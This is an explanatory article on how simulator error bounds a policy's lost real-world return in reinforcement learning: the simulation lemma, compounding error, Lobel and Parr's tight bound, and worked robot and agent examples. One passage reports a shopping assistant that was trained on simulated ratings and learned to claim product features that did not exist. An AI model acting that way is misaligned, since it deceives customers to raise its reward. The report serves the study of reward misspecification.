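# How simulator error turns into lost real-world return: the simulation lemma, compounding error and objective mismatch

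## What a designer who relies on simulated reward needs to bound

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Designers often do this training in a simulator, which also supplies the reward. Every simulator contains some error, so the resulting policy (the rule for choosing actions) may earn less in the real world than it did in the simulator, and less than some other policy would have earned. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It uses the simulator's error on a single step to limit how far a policy's simulated score can be from its real one. To use the lemma, a designer first has to decide which loss matters, because the literature uses at least three.

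### Why designers simulate the reward

Robot designers rely on simulators mostly because real-world data is expensive. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardware prices and the need for human attendance limit how much data a real robot can collect, whereas current simulators run thousands of robots in parallel. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a retailer that fits a demand model to its stores' past sales and uses it to compute each store's orders, as a cheaper alternative to randomised trials. For software agents, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives other reasons to simulate, including that some operations can't be undone and that outsiders can't copy proprietary systems.

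Some outcomes are hard to score right away. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper can rate the conversation as soon as it ends, but whether the advice was good depends on the later purchase. Exposing people to bad purchases for training raises practical and ethical problems, so the researchers had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase and showed that to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

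Designers use roughly three kinds of simulator. A physics engine computes a machine's next state from equations of motion, but most engines treat robot links as perfectly rigid and few model the battery. The designer usually writes the reward as a formula over the simulated state. A learned world model is estimated from recorded data instead. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version, which counts how often each next state followed each action in each state, divides by the number of times that action was taken in that state, and averages the rewards. Neural networks are used when there are too many states to count.

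The newest kind of simulator is a language model that simulates a software environment or a human user. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the documentation for a set of tools, the interaction so far and one sample run. The model then wrote the reply that each tool call would have produced, without a real database. At the end, it also judged whether the agent had finished the task and assigned a reward of 1 or 0.

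Papers disagree about how faithful such a simulator has to be. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), which uses a small language model to simulate both the tools and the user, holds that "reasonable and consistent interaction feedback is enough." The Qwen Team's results suggest that simulator quality matters. Its agent scored 47.9 on a benchmark of everyday digital tasks before training, 55.0 after training in a purpose-built simulator, and 47.8 after training with a general-purpose language model as the simulator. This comparison covers only two simulators and one agent, and it doesn't show how much error is too much.

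### States, policies and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses throughout. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a next state s′. Two functions describe the environment: P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state, and R(s, a), the expected reward, which here always lies between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything from the past that affects what happens next. For a program that answers a customer's messages, that means the whole conversation so far and the contents of the database the program uses.

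A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(π) is the expected return. Lobel and Parr (2024) note in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that γ can also be read as the probability that the run continues after each step, and 1 − γ as the probability that it ends. The average run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is called the effective horizon. Since no reward exceeds 1, this is also the largest possible value.

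The simulator is a second Markov decision process with the same states, actions and discount factor, but with its own transition probabilities P_sim and reward function R_sim. A policy π therefore also has a value in the simulator, V_sim(π).

Two more tools come up constantly. The occupancy of a policy is the share of its discounted time that it spends in each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

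The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. Occupancy separates where a policy goes from what it earns there, because the value is the effective horizon times the average reward under the occupancy:

V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)

The total variation (TV) distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a real robot stays upright after a certain movement with probability 0.90 and falls with probability 0.10, while the simulator's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the TV distance is 0.05. Many papers, including those by Lobel and Parr and by Luo and colleagues, instead use the L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences over all outcomes and is always twice the TV distance (0.10 here). Some papers also drop the factor 1 − γ from the occupancy, so that it sums to the effective horizon. Everything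 below uses TV and occupancies that sum to one.

### Two running examples

In Example A, a walking robot has to follow a commanded speed, and the task has no natural end. At every control step the robot earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely it matches that speed. The discount factor is 0.99, so the effective horizon is 100 steps and the maximum value is 100. A reward 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as one now. A policy that earns 0.7 per step on average has a value of 70.

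Example B is a 50-step task in which an agent works through a customer's request with a set of software tools. The only score comes after the last step, when a grader marks the result pass (1) or fail (0). Training runs like this are common. Li and colleagues allowed up to 40 rounds of interaction, and the Qwen Team allowed up to 50. There is no discounting, so the fixed length, H = 50, replaces the effective horizon, and the occupancy is a plain average over the 50 steps. The value of a policy is its probability of passing, so the maximum is 1 even though the horizon is 50. All the reward arrives at step 50, even if the agent made the mistake that made it fail much earlier.

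A guarantee is useful only if it bounds the loss below these maxima. A bound of 100 in Example A, or of 1 in Example B, is vacuous because no policy could lose more than that.

### Evaluation gap, policy loss and optimism

The evaluation gap is the simulator's error on one fixed policy π, the difference between V_sim(π) and V(π). Robotics and agent research use the same idea under other names. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap and take its absolute value, while *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign, defining the gap as simulated score minus real score.

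The policy loss is the real-world return lost by choosing a policy in the simulator. It equals V(π_best) − V(π_sim), where V is a policy's value in the real environment, π_best is the policy with the highest real value, and π_sim is the policy that training in the simulator produced. The policy loss is usually what the designer cares about, but it is harder to observe than the evaluation gap because nobody knows π_best.

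Optimism is the signed evaluation gap of the chosen policy, V_sim(π_sim) − V(π_sim), or how far its real return falls short of its simulated return. The three numbers can vary quite independently, as some invented values on the scale of Example A show.

| Error in the simulator | Best policy, real / simulated | Chosen policy, real / simulated | Optimism | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates a mediocre policy | 90 / 88 | 70 / 95 | 25 | 20 |
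| Underrates the best policy | 90 / 60 | 70 / 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Halves every reward | 90 / 45 | 90 / 45 | −45 | 0 |

A simulator that halves every reward is badly wrong about every policy but does no harm, because the ranking of policies stays the same. The case in the middle row is more worrying. The designer expected 70 and got 70, so has no reason to suspect a loss of 20 points. The retailer in Parikh and colleagues can face the same problem. If a store keeps its usual orders and sells out, the sales data show that the stock sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too.

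Lobel and Parr connect the quantities by adding and subtracting the simulated values of both policies:

V(π_best) − V(π_sim) = (V(π_best) − V_sim(π_best)) + (V_sim(π_best) − V_sim(π_sim)) + (V_sim(π_sim) − V(π_sim))

With the numbers in the top row, this reads 20 = 2 − 7 + 25. If training found the policy with the highest simulated value, the middle bracket is never positive, so the policy loss is at most the amount by which the simulator underrates the best policy plus its optimism about the chosen one. If the evaluation gap is also below some number for every policy, the policy loss is below twice that number. If training fell short of the highest simulated value, the shortfall is added to both bounds. The designer also needs to bound the simulator's error on π_best, a policy they may never run, and testing the chosen policy doesn't bound that error.

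Optimism tends to be positive even when the simulator's errors average zero. Suppose ten policies are all worth exactly 50, and the simulator's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The highest of the ten simulated scores will be about 57.7 on average, so the winner will look almost 8 points better than it is. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) proves a general version for robot controllers that train on randomly drawn physical parameters. It defines "simulation optimization bias" as the expected simulated score of the winner minus the best true score of any policy, where a policy's true score is its average over all parameter settings. This bias is never negative, and it equals average optimism minus average policy loss. In the top row of the table,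 the bias is 95 − 90 = 5, which equals 25 − 20. The paper's "optimality gap" is the policy loss.

A simulator can greatly overestimate the return of a chosen policy even when no other policy would do better. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, in which no assignment could beat a random one. They fitted a predictive model, used it to choose assignments, and scored those assignments with a model, as published studies do. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22 to 75%. The experiment doesn't show how much of those gains was genuine, but it makes the simulated score of a chosen policy very weak evidence of its worth.

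### Wrong scores and wrong states

A simulated reward can be wrong because the simulator gives the wrong score to a state it simulated correctly, or because it correctly scores a state that would not have occurred in the real world. Liu and colleagues make much the same distinction for reinforcement learning in simulators generally. They separate reward errors that arise because the designer modelled the task incompletely from those that arise because mismatches in observations, actions or transitions affected the outcome. For language-model agents, they describe a scoring error in which the simulated reward does not account for the delays and fees of real use.

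The occupancy formula splits the evaluation gap exactly along this line. With d_sim for the policy's occupancy in the simulator,

V_sim(π) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × ( Σ d_sim (R_sim − R) + Σ (d_sim − d) R )

The left-hand sum contains only errors in reward, and the right-hand sum contains only errors in which states the policy visits. Suppose that in Example A the robot is either walking well, with a reward of 1, or stumbling, with a reward of 0. In the simulator it walks well 80% of the time, compared with 70% in reality, and stumbling earns 0.2 instead of 0. The simulated value is 84 and the real value is 70. Of the 14-point difference, 4 points come from rewarding stumbling and 10 from overestimating how often the robot walks well.

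Plain scoring errors are easy to find in work with language models. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people took the place of the simulated customers in a benchmark of service tasks. The benchmark's pass-or-fail reward, which checks whether the final database exactly matches the expected one, was largely unrelated to how good people found the service. Liang and colleagues found a similar mismatch during training. When they rewarded a shopping assistant for ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, the ratings rose while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero, partly because the assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Simulating the purchase before collecting the rating fixed much of this, but it shifted some of the risk to the simulated purchase, since the rating now depends on whether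 that purchase resembles a real one.

Li and colleagues give a clear example of a wrong state. An agent asked for a customer's details, and the simulating model, which had no such record, made up an email address, a birth date, a payment card and a reservation number. If the agent then changes the booking with that card, it may deserve a passing grade, but in a situation that no real customer would have created. A stricter grader would not help. In Example B the two errors can also compound, because the model that invents the tool's reply is often the model that grades the result. If it wrongly accepts a malformed request, it may well count the request as done.

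The designer can check reward error and transition error one step at a time. Over all state-action pairs, let ε_R be the largest difference between R_sim(s, a) and R(s, a), and ε_P the largest TV distance between P_sim(· | s, a) and P(· | s, a). Both measure error in a single step, but the robot in Example A has an effective horizon of 100 steps, and the agent in Example B takes 50 steps before it is scored.

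## Computing the worst-case bound from one-step error

Checking a simulator one step at a time gives the designer ε_R and ε_P, but the evaluation gap builds up over a whole run. The simulation lemma relates these one-step errors to the gap. Most papers quote the lemma as an inequality, which follows from an exact equation for the gap. The equation is also useful because it shows where an error contributes to the gap and by how much.

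### What the lemma was for

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, wanted an algorithm that learns to act well in an unknown environment within a limited number of actions. Earlier algorithms for the general problem were proven to find the best policy eventually, but with no limit on how long that would take. Their algorithm, E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), counts what followed each action in each state, and treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. It then builds a simulator from the known states, with a single dead-end state replacing all the others, and computes two policies in it, one that maximizes return and one that maximizes the chance of reaching the dead end. If the first policy is good enough, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise it follows the second, which is likely to reach an unknown state in the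 real environment.

The lemma determines how many visits to a state count as "often enough". E³ works only if every policy has about the same return in the simulator as in reality. Kearns and Singh proved that this holds if every estimated reward and transition probability is within α of its true value, where α is of the order of (ε/(N × T × G))². Here ε is the error in return that the designer will tolerate, N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter and G is the largest return possible in T steps. Halving ε makes α four times smaller, which in their analysis requires sixteen times as many visits to each state.

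Later versions of the lemma usually omit N. Kearns and Singh needed it because they bounded the error in each probability separately, and small errors in many probabilities add up. With 1,000 possible next states, an error of 0.001 in each probability can amount to a TV distance of 0.5. Bounding the TV distance directly removes the need for N and also permits a shorter proof. Kearns and Singh set aside the runs that pass through very improbable transitions and compared the probabilities of the remaining runs one by one, whereas the modern proof compares values.

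E³ can also improve its simulator by visiting the states where it has the least data. A designer with a fixed simulator can use the same inequality but can't improve the simulator this way.

### An exact equation for the gap

Take one policy π and hold it fixed. Let v(s) be its expected return in reality when it starts from state s, and v_sim(s) its expected return from s in the simulator. V(π) and V_sim(π) are the averages of these over the starting states, which reality and the simulator share. Each function satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the return into the reward now and the discounted value of wherever the policy ends up next:

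v(s) = E[R(s, a) + γ v(s′)], with a drawn from π and s′ from P

v_sim(s) = E[R_sim(s, a) + γ v_sim(s′)], with a drawn from π and s′ from P_sim

Now imagine a run that takes place in reality for its first n steps and continues in the simulator from then on. With n = 0 the whole run is simulated, and its expected return is V_sim(π). As n grows, the expected return approaches V(π), because discounting shrinks whatever part is still simulated. Going from n to n + 1 replaces one simulated step by a real one. If that step starts in state s with action a, the replacement lowers the return by

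g(s, a) = R_sim(s, a) − R(s, a) + γ × Σ (P_sim(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) v_sim(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′. Both versions of the run continue in the simulator afterwards, which is why v_sim measures the worth of the next state in both. The run reached s by real steps, so the average of g uses the states that the policy visits in reality. Adding up all the replacements, each discounted by γⁿ, gives the whole gap:

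V_sim(π) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s, a) g(s, a)

Here d is the policy's real occupancy, and the equation is exact. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), a different group from the 2022 survey team, proved the version without reward error in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. They called it a telescoping lemma because the intermediate runs cancel in pairs. The name "simulation lemma" is ambiguous. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it for an exact equation of this kind, as does Jamieson's university lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* list the equation under "performance difference lemma".

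A simple case of Example A illustrates the equation. Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step until it falls, and 0 afterwards. It falls with probability 0.010 per step in reality and 0.005 in the simulator. With a discount factor of 0.99, the real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.3 and the simulated value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 66.9, so the gap is 16.6. While the robot is walking, the simulator overestimates its probability of staying upright by 0.005. The simulated value of being upright is 66.9, so g = 0.99 × 0.005 × 66.9 = 0.331. A fallen robot earns nothing in either case, so g = 0 after a fall. The real robot spends 50.25% of its discounted time walking, so the equation gives 100 × 0.5025 × 0.331 = 16.6, which matches the gap.

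The same argument works in the other direction, with runs that begin in the simulator and finish in reality. The result has the same shape, but the average runs over the simulated occupancy d_sim, and the real value function v takes the place of v_sim:

V_sim(π) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d_sim(s, a) × [R_sim(s, a) − R(s, a) + γ × Σ (P_sim(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) v(s′)]

For the falling robot this is 100 × 0.669 × (0.99 × 0.005 × 50.3), or 16.6 once more.

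The two forms require different measurements. With the real occupancy, the designer has to run the policy on the real robot and compare each next state with the simulator's prediction, but can compute v_sim by simulation alone. With the simulated occupancy, the simulator supplies the states, but the comparison needs the real value function, which is unknown. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses the simulated form because it trains from a fixed set of recordings and cannot run new policies. It replaces the unknown term with an upper bound based on the simulator's one-step error.

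### From the equation to the bound

We can get a guarantee without knowing which states the policy visits by assuming the largest one-step error at every step. The reward part of g is at most ε_R everywhere, so its average is also at most ε_R, and multiplying by the effective horizon gives at most ε_R/(1 − γ).

For the transition part, two distributions at TV distance ε_P differ by a share ε_P of probability that sits on different next states. Moving that share changes the expected value of the next state by at most ε_P times the distance between the best state and the worst one. With rewards between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the change is at most ε_P/(1 − γ). Multiplying by γ and by the effective horizon, and adding the reward part, gives the simulation lemma:

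|V_sim(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P/(1 − γ)²

The bound still holds if the simulator's rewards fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because the proof can use the form with the real value function, whose range depends only on the real rewards.

One of the two horizon factors on ε_P counts the steps on which the simulator can make an error, and the reward term has it too. The other measures how much a single wrong transition can change the return. A wrong reward affects the return once, but a wrong next state can change every reward after it, up to a whole effective horizon's worth. The extra γ appears because a transition affects rewards only from the next step on. In Example A the bound is 100 ε_R + 9,900 ε_P, so an error of 0.01 changes the return by at most 1 point if it is in the reward and by up to 99 points if it is in the transitions. The survey by Luo and colleagues calls reward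 error mild compared with transition error in this sense. The comparison assumes that both errors are equally small, which isn't guaranteed when a language model assigns the reward.

Published versions of the bound differ by a factor of two, which matters when the bound is close to vacuous. Lobel and Parr give the constant above, written for the L1 distance. *Approximate Planning* multiplies the L1 distance by the largest possible value, which gives 20,000 ε_P in Example A. *CyberWorld* (2026), which applies the lemma to a learned simulator for cyber defence, gives 2γ/(1 − γ)², or 19,800 times its one-step error. The larger constants are correct but looser than necessary. Both next-state distributions sum to one, so subtracting the same number from the value of every state does not change the difference between the two expectations. Subtracting half the maximum shifts the values from the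 range 0 to 100 to the range −50 to 50, which halves the bound.

In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the bound for tasks of fixed length. The gap is at most a sum over the steps, where each step contributes its average reward error plus the TV distance times the range of the simulator's value function at the next step. If every step can earn up to 1, the bound over H steps is H ε_R + ½ H (H − 1) ε_P. The ½ appears because later errors affect fewer remaining steps. For 50 steps, ε_P is multiplied by 1,225.

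Example B has a much tighter bound because its only reward is the final pass or fail. All its values lie between 0 and 1, however many steps remain, so a wrong transition can change the expected return by at most 1. The bound becomes ε_R + 49 ε_P, where ε_R is the error in the final score and 49 is the number of transitions before the last action. If the distribution of simulated tool replies is within 0.01 of the real one at each step, the simulated pass rate is within 0.49 of the real one, plus any error in the grading. A true pass rate of 40% could then appear as high as 89% in simulation.

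### What the bound is worth in Example A

An ε_P of 0.005 sounds like a good simulator. It means that one could pair simulated and real steps so that they led to the same next state at least 199 times out of 200, whatever the robot was doing. With no reward error the lemma gives

0.99 × 0.005/(0.01)² = 49.5

out of a maximum of 100. The next table sets ε_R to zero throughout and also lists the bound on policy loss, which is twice as large if training finds the best policy in the simulator.

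| ε_P | Bound on the evaluation gap | Bound on the policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 198 (vacuous) |

The gap bound becomes vacuous when ε_P reaches (1 − γ)/γ, about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99, and the loss bound becomes vacuous at half that. Both thresholds shrink as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.995, an effective horizon of 200 steps, a TV error of 0.005 makes the gap bound almost as large as the full range of possible returns. Lobel and Parr give a tighter formula that never exceeds the maximum, though for very small errors it gives nearly the same numbers.

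The falling robot had ε_P = 0.005 and a true gap of 16.6, about a third of the bound of 49.5. The equation accounts for the whole difference. The bound assumes that the simulator's error applies at every moment, but the real robot is upright for only 50.25% of its discounted time. It also assumes that a fall loses 100 points, but in the simulator it loses only 66.9. Multiplying 49.5 by 0.5025 and by 0.669 gives 16.6.

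Getting ε_P down to 0.005 can take a lot of data. Suppose a designer estimates the simulator's transition probabilities by counting outcomes in an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions. By an inequality derived in Jamieson's lecture for how quickly such estimates approach the true probabilities, about 14 million trials of each state-action pair are enough to reach 0.005 for every pair with 95% confidence. That makes 141 billion trials in total to guarantee a gap of at most 49.5.

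The same lecture shows that a designer who only wants a good policy needs far fewer samples. The number above grows with the number of state-action pairs times the number of states. If only the best policy's value has to be right, the number of samples grows with the number of pairs alone, though the simulator may still be inaccurate in most of its details. Fewer samples are enough because counting errors are random. They make some next-state probabilities too high and others too low, and mostly cancel in the expected value of a function that doesn't depend on the same data. The simulation lemma doesn't account for this cancellation, since ε_P measures only the size of an error and the proof assumes the most harmful direction. The sharper argument doesn't help with a physics engine that always has too little friction, because its errors all point the same way.

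### From the gap to the policy loss

The lemma bounds the gap between simulated and real return for one policy at a time, but ε_R and ε_P don't depend on the policy. If they bound the simulator's one-step error at every state-action pair, the lemma's bound holds for all policies at once, including one that training selected because the simulator overestimated its return.

The policy loss is at most the evaluation gaps of the best real policy and the chosen policy added together, plus any shortfall of the optimiser in the simulator. The lemma limits each gap. With δ for the shortfall, the highest simulated value minus the simulated value of π_sim, this gives

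V(π_best) − V(π_sim) ≤ 2 × (ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P/(1 − γ)²) + δ

*Approximate Planning* and Zhu and colleagues both include this shortfall, δ, which adds to the loss bound without a horizon factor. With ε_P = 0.001 and a policy 3 points below the best in the simulator, the bound in Example A is 19.8 + 3 = 22.8. The designer rarely knows δ exactly, because finding the best simulated policy is hard in a large environment. But more simulated training can reduce δ without any real-world data.

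A robot with two possible gaits can lose nearly as much as the doubled bound allows. Each gait earns 1 per step until the robot falls and 0 afterwards. With the careful gait the real robot never falls, and with the loose gait it has a 2 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step. The simulator gives both gaits a 1 in 10,000 chance, so its error is ε_P = 0.0001 for each. Both gaits are worth 99.02 in the simulator, so training may settle on either, and a tiny further error could make it favour the loose one. In reality the careful gait is worth 100 and the loose one 98.06. Choosing the loose gait therefore loses 1.94, compared with a gap bound of 0.99 and a doubled bound of 1.98.

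A designer who can test the chosen policy can measure its gap and needs the lemma only to bound the gap of the best policy. Suppose ε_P = 0.005, and trials on the real robot show that the chosen policy earns 5 points less than in the simulator. Those 5 points replace one of the two worst-case gaps, and the loss bound falls from 99 to 54.5 plus δ, ignoring the sampling error of the trials.

### Which assumptions a real simulator breaks

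The proof compares two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, but simulators seldom share these with the real system. If a physics engine leaves out the battery, its state has no entry for charge, so two real situations that behave differently become one state in the simulator. Language models instead produce states that don't exist. The one Li and colleagues used made up a payment card for a customer it had no record of. The form of the equation with the real occupancy still works for an invented state, because it needs only the simulator's value for that state. The form with the simulated occupancy doesn't, because it needs the real next-state distribution for a state that never occurs in reality.

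Both processes also have to be Markov in a state that the policy can observe. Kearns and Singh listed observability and very large state spaces as caveats to their results. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark of how accurately language models simulate software environments, describes a setting in which the simulating model receives only the earlier interactions and must infer the current state from them. Defining the state as the entire history restores the Markov property, and the lemma then holds. But hardly any history occurs twice, so nobody can estimate the one-step error at a given state by repeated trials.

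The assumption that fails most often in practice is that the error is small at every state-action pair. The survey by Luo and colleagues points out that designers train a simulator to be accurate on average over recorded data, whereas ε_P is a maximum over all pairs, which is hard to keep small and hard to check. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that, for one action in one state, it assigns probability 1 to the wrong next state. Then ε_P = 1 and the bound in Example A is 9,900, even for a policy that never visits that state and so has a true gap of zero. The exact equation would give zero because it weights each error by occupancy, which is also what makes guarantees from average error possible.

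Even a very accurate physics engine can have a TV error of 1 everywhere, because TV distance ignores how close a wrong prediction is. If the engine predicts a joint angle of exactly 30.00 degrees and the real joint always ends up at 30.01, the two distributions have no outcome in common. The exact equation still holds, and only the last step of the proof needs to change. Luo, Xu and colleagues replace TV distance with the ordinary distance between the predicted and real next states. They assume that the simulator's value function is Lipschitz, meaning that the values of two states differ by at most L per unit of distance between them. The gap is then at most γ/(1 − γ) × L × the average prediction error along the policy's real path. If values change by at most 10 points per degree of joint angle and the engine is off by 0.01 degrees on average, the gap in Example A is at most 99 × 10 × 0.01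 = 9.9 points.

L is hard to find. Yu and colleagues considered this route but preferred the TV version because the assumption is generally impossible to verify in their setting. For environments without randomness, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound from simpler quantities: how sensitive the next state, the policy and the reward are to small changes. The bound applies only if a small difference between two states grows by a factor of less than 1/γ at each step under the policy. With γ = 0.99, that allows growth of about 1% per step, which a legged robot starting to topple will exceed.

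## Following the error over the horizon

In the simulation lemma, the bound on misplaced probability grows by ε_P at every step. With ε_P = 0.005, it reaches 1 after 200 steps and keeps growing, even though misplaced probability cannot exceed 1. Lobel and Parr showed that this makes the lemma vacuous at long horizons, and they replaced it with a bound that is exact in the worst case.

### Simulated and real runs that stay together

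Suppose the policy runs in reality and in the simulator side by side, with the two runs paired so that they agree as often as their probabilities allow. While both runs are in the same state, they can take the same action, and they then reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε_P. The probability that they have never separated after t steps is therefore at least (1 − ε_P)ᵗ.

Lobel and Parr express this through overlap. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it always equals 1 minus the TV distance. For the robot that stays upright with probability 0.90 in reality and 0.95 in the simulator, the overlap is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε_P of the overlap that existed before it. The TV distance between the real and simulated states after t steps is therefore at most

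1 − (1 − ε_P)ᵗ

The additive rule gives t × ε_P instead. With ε_P = 0.005, the two rules are close after 50 steps, when the overlap rule gives 0.22 and the additive rule 0.25. After 200 steps they give 0.63 and 1. After 400 steps the additive rule gives 2, although no TV distance can exceed 1. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which analyses agents that simulate the outcomes of several candidate actions and pick the best, caps the sum at 1. Even with the cap, the additive rule counts every pair as separated at step 200, when more than a third must still be together.

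The lemma's transition term follows from the additive rule. If a share t × ε_P of the runs is in the wrong state at step t, and each loses a full reward of 1, the discounted total is Σ γᵗ × t × ε_P = γ ε_P/(1 − γ)².

Pairs that have never separated also share their whole history, so the argument covers rewards that depend on the entire run, such as a score from a grader that reads the full transcript. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) note that a simulator that gives whole runs their correct probabilities also gives the correct expected return for every reward function. They consider this unachievable in large environments and usually more than the designer needs.

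### A bound that never exceeds the maximum

At step t, the real and simulated runs share at least (1 − ε_P)ᵗ of their probability. On the shared part both runs are in the same state, so their expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the rest, the worst case is that one run earns 1 and the other earns 0. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_P)ᵗ

Discounting each step by γᵗ and adding them up gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

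|V_sim(π) − V(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P))

Unlike the lemma, this bound requires simulated rewards between 0 and 1. If some fall outside that range, the designer can clip them, because clipping never moves a simulated reward further from the real one.

Without reward error, the new bound is easy to get from the old one. If the lemma's bound is x times the largest possible return, Lobel and Parr's is x/(1 + x) times it. In Example A, where the maximum is 100, this gives:

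| ε_P | Lemma's bound on the gap | Lobel and Parr's bound on the gap | Twice that, for the policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.05 | 495 (vacuous) | 83.2 | 166 (vacuous) |

The improvement is large for large errors and almost nothing for small ones. Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is the first-order approximation to their bound around zero error, so no bound that grows in proportion to the errors can be tighter than the lemma and still hold for small errors.

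They prove that their bound is tight using an example with two states, a good one with reward 1 at every step and a bad one with reward 0. In reality, the policy can't leave either state. In the simulator, the good state's reward is 1 − ε_R, and each step from it leads to the bad state with probability ε_P. Starting from the good state, the real value is 1/(1 − γ) and the simulated value is (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P)), so the gap equals the bound exactly.

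With no reward error, this is the falling robot from the previous section, except that the real robot never falls. If the simulated robot falls with probability 0.005 per step, its value is 66.9 and the real robot's is 100, a gap of 33.1. The gap is the same if the two are swapped, so that the simulator is optimistic and only the real robot falls. In the earlier version both robots could fall, and the same one-step error produced a gap of only 16.6.

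In the two-state example, ε_P acts like extra discounting. Besides the run ending, which γ already accounts for, the simulator's error adds another way to stop earning, so the effective discount factor falls from γ to γ(1 − ε_P). With ε_P = 0.005, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.985, and the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to 66.9. As a share of the maximum, the gap is

γ ε_P/(1 − γ + γ ε_P)

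This is the probability that the error occurs before the run ends on its own. The important comparison is therefore between ε_P and 1 − γ. When the two are equal, as in the table's 0.01 row, the simulator can be wrong by about half the maximum return.

### Whether the doubled bound is also tight

Lobel and Parr prove tightness only for the evaluation gap of a fixed policy. For the policy loss they double the bound, which could in principle be too pessimistic. To reach the doubled bound, a single simulator would have to underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the chosen policy's return, each by the maximum amount.

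The robot with two gaits came close to the doubled bound, and another small example reaches it exactly. A robot starts in a state with two possible actions. There is also a dead end, where the reward is 0 forever, and a safe state, where the reward is 1 forever.

- Action 1 pays 1. In reality the robot stays where it is, but in the simulator it falls into the dead end with probability ε_P.
- Action 2 pays 1 − γ ε_P/(1 − γ). With probability ε_P the robot leaves the starting state, for the dead end in reality and for the safe state in the simulator.

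With ε_P = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, action 2 gives a reward of 0.505 per step. Both actions are worth 66.9 in the simulator, so a tiny bonus for action 2 is enough for training to select it. In reality, always taking action 1 is worth 100 and always taking action 2 is worth 33.8. The policy loss is therefore 66.2, exactly twice the bound on the gap.

The construction works as long as the reward for action 2 isn't negative, which holds up to ε_P = (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.0101. At that point the doubled bound reaches the maximum return, so the bound is tight wherever it isn't vacuous. A designer can't get a better guarantee from ε_P alone and needs to know something else about the task, the simulator or the policy.

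### How accurate the simulator has to be

The designer can also work backwards from the loss they would accept. Suppose the designer in Example A wants to guarantee a policy loss of at most 5 points out of 100, with perfect rewards and training that finds the best simulated policy. The gap must then be at most 2.5 points for every policy. If q is the allowed gap as a share of the maximum, here 0.025, the required accuracy is

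ε_P ≤ (1 − γ)/γ × q/(1 − q)

which comes to about 0.00026. In the worst state and for the worst action, the simulator may misplace at most about one transition in 3,900. The ordinary lemma requires 0.00025, so the tighter analysis barely helps a designer who wants a strong guarantee.

Reward errors use part of the same allowance. If the simulated reward may be wrong by 0.01 everywhere, that uses 2 of the 5 points, and ε_P must be no more than about 0.00016. A reward error of 0.025 uses all 5 points, leaving no room for transition error.

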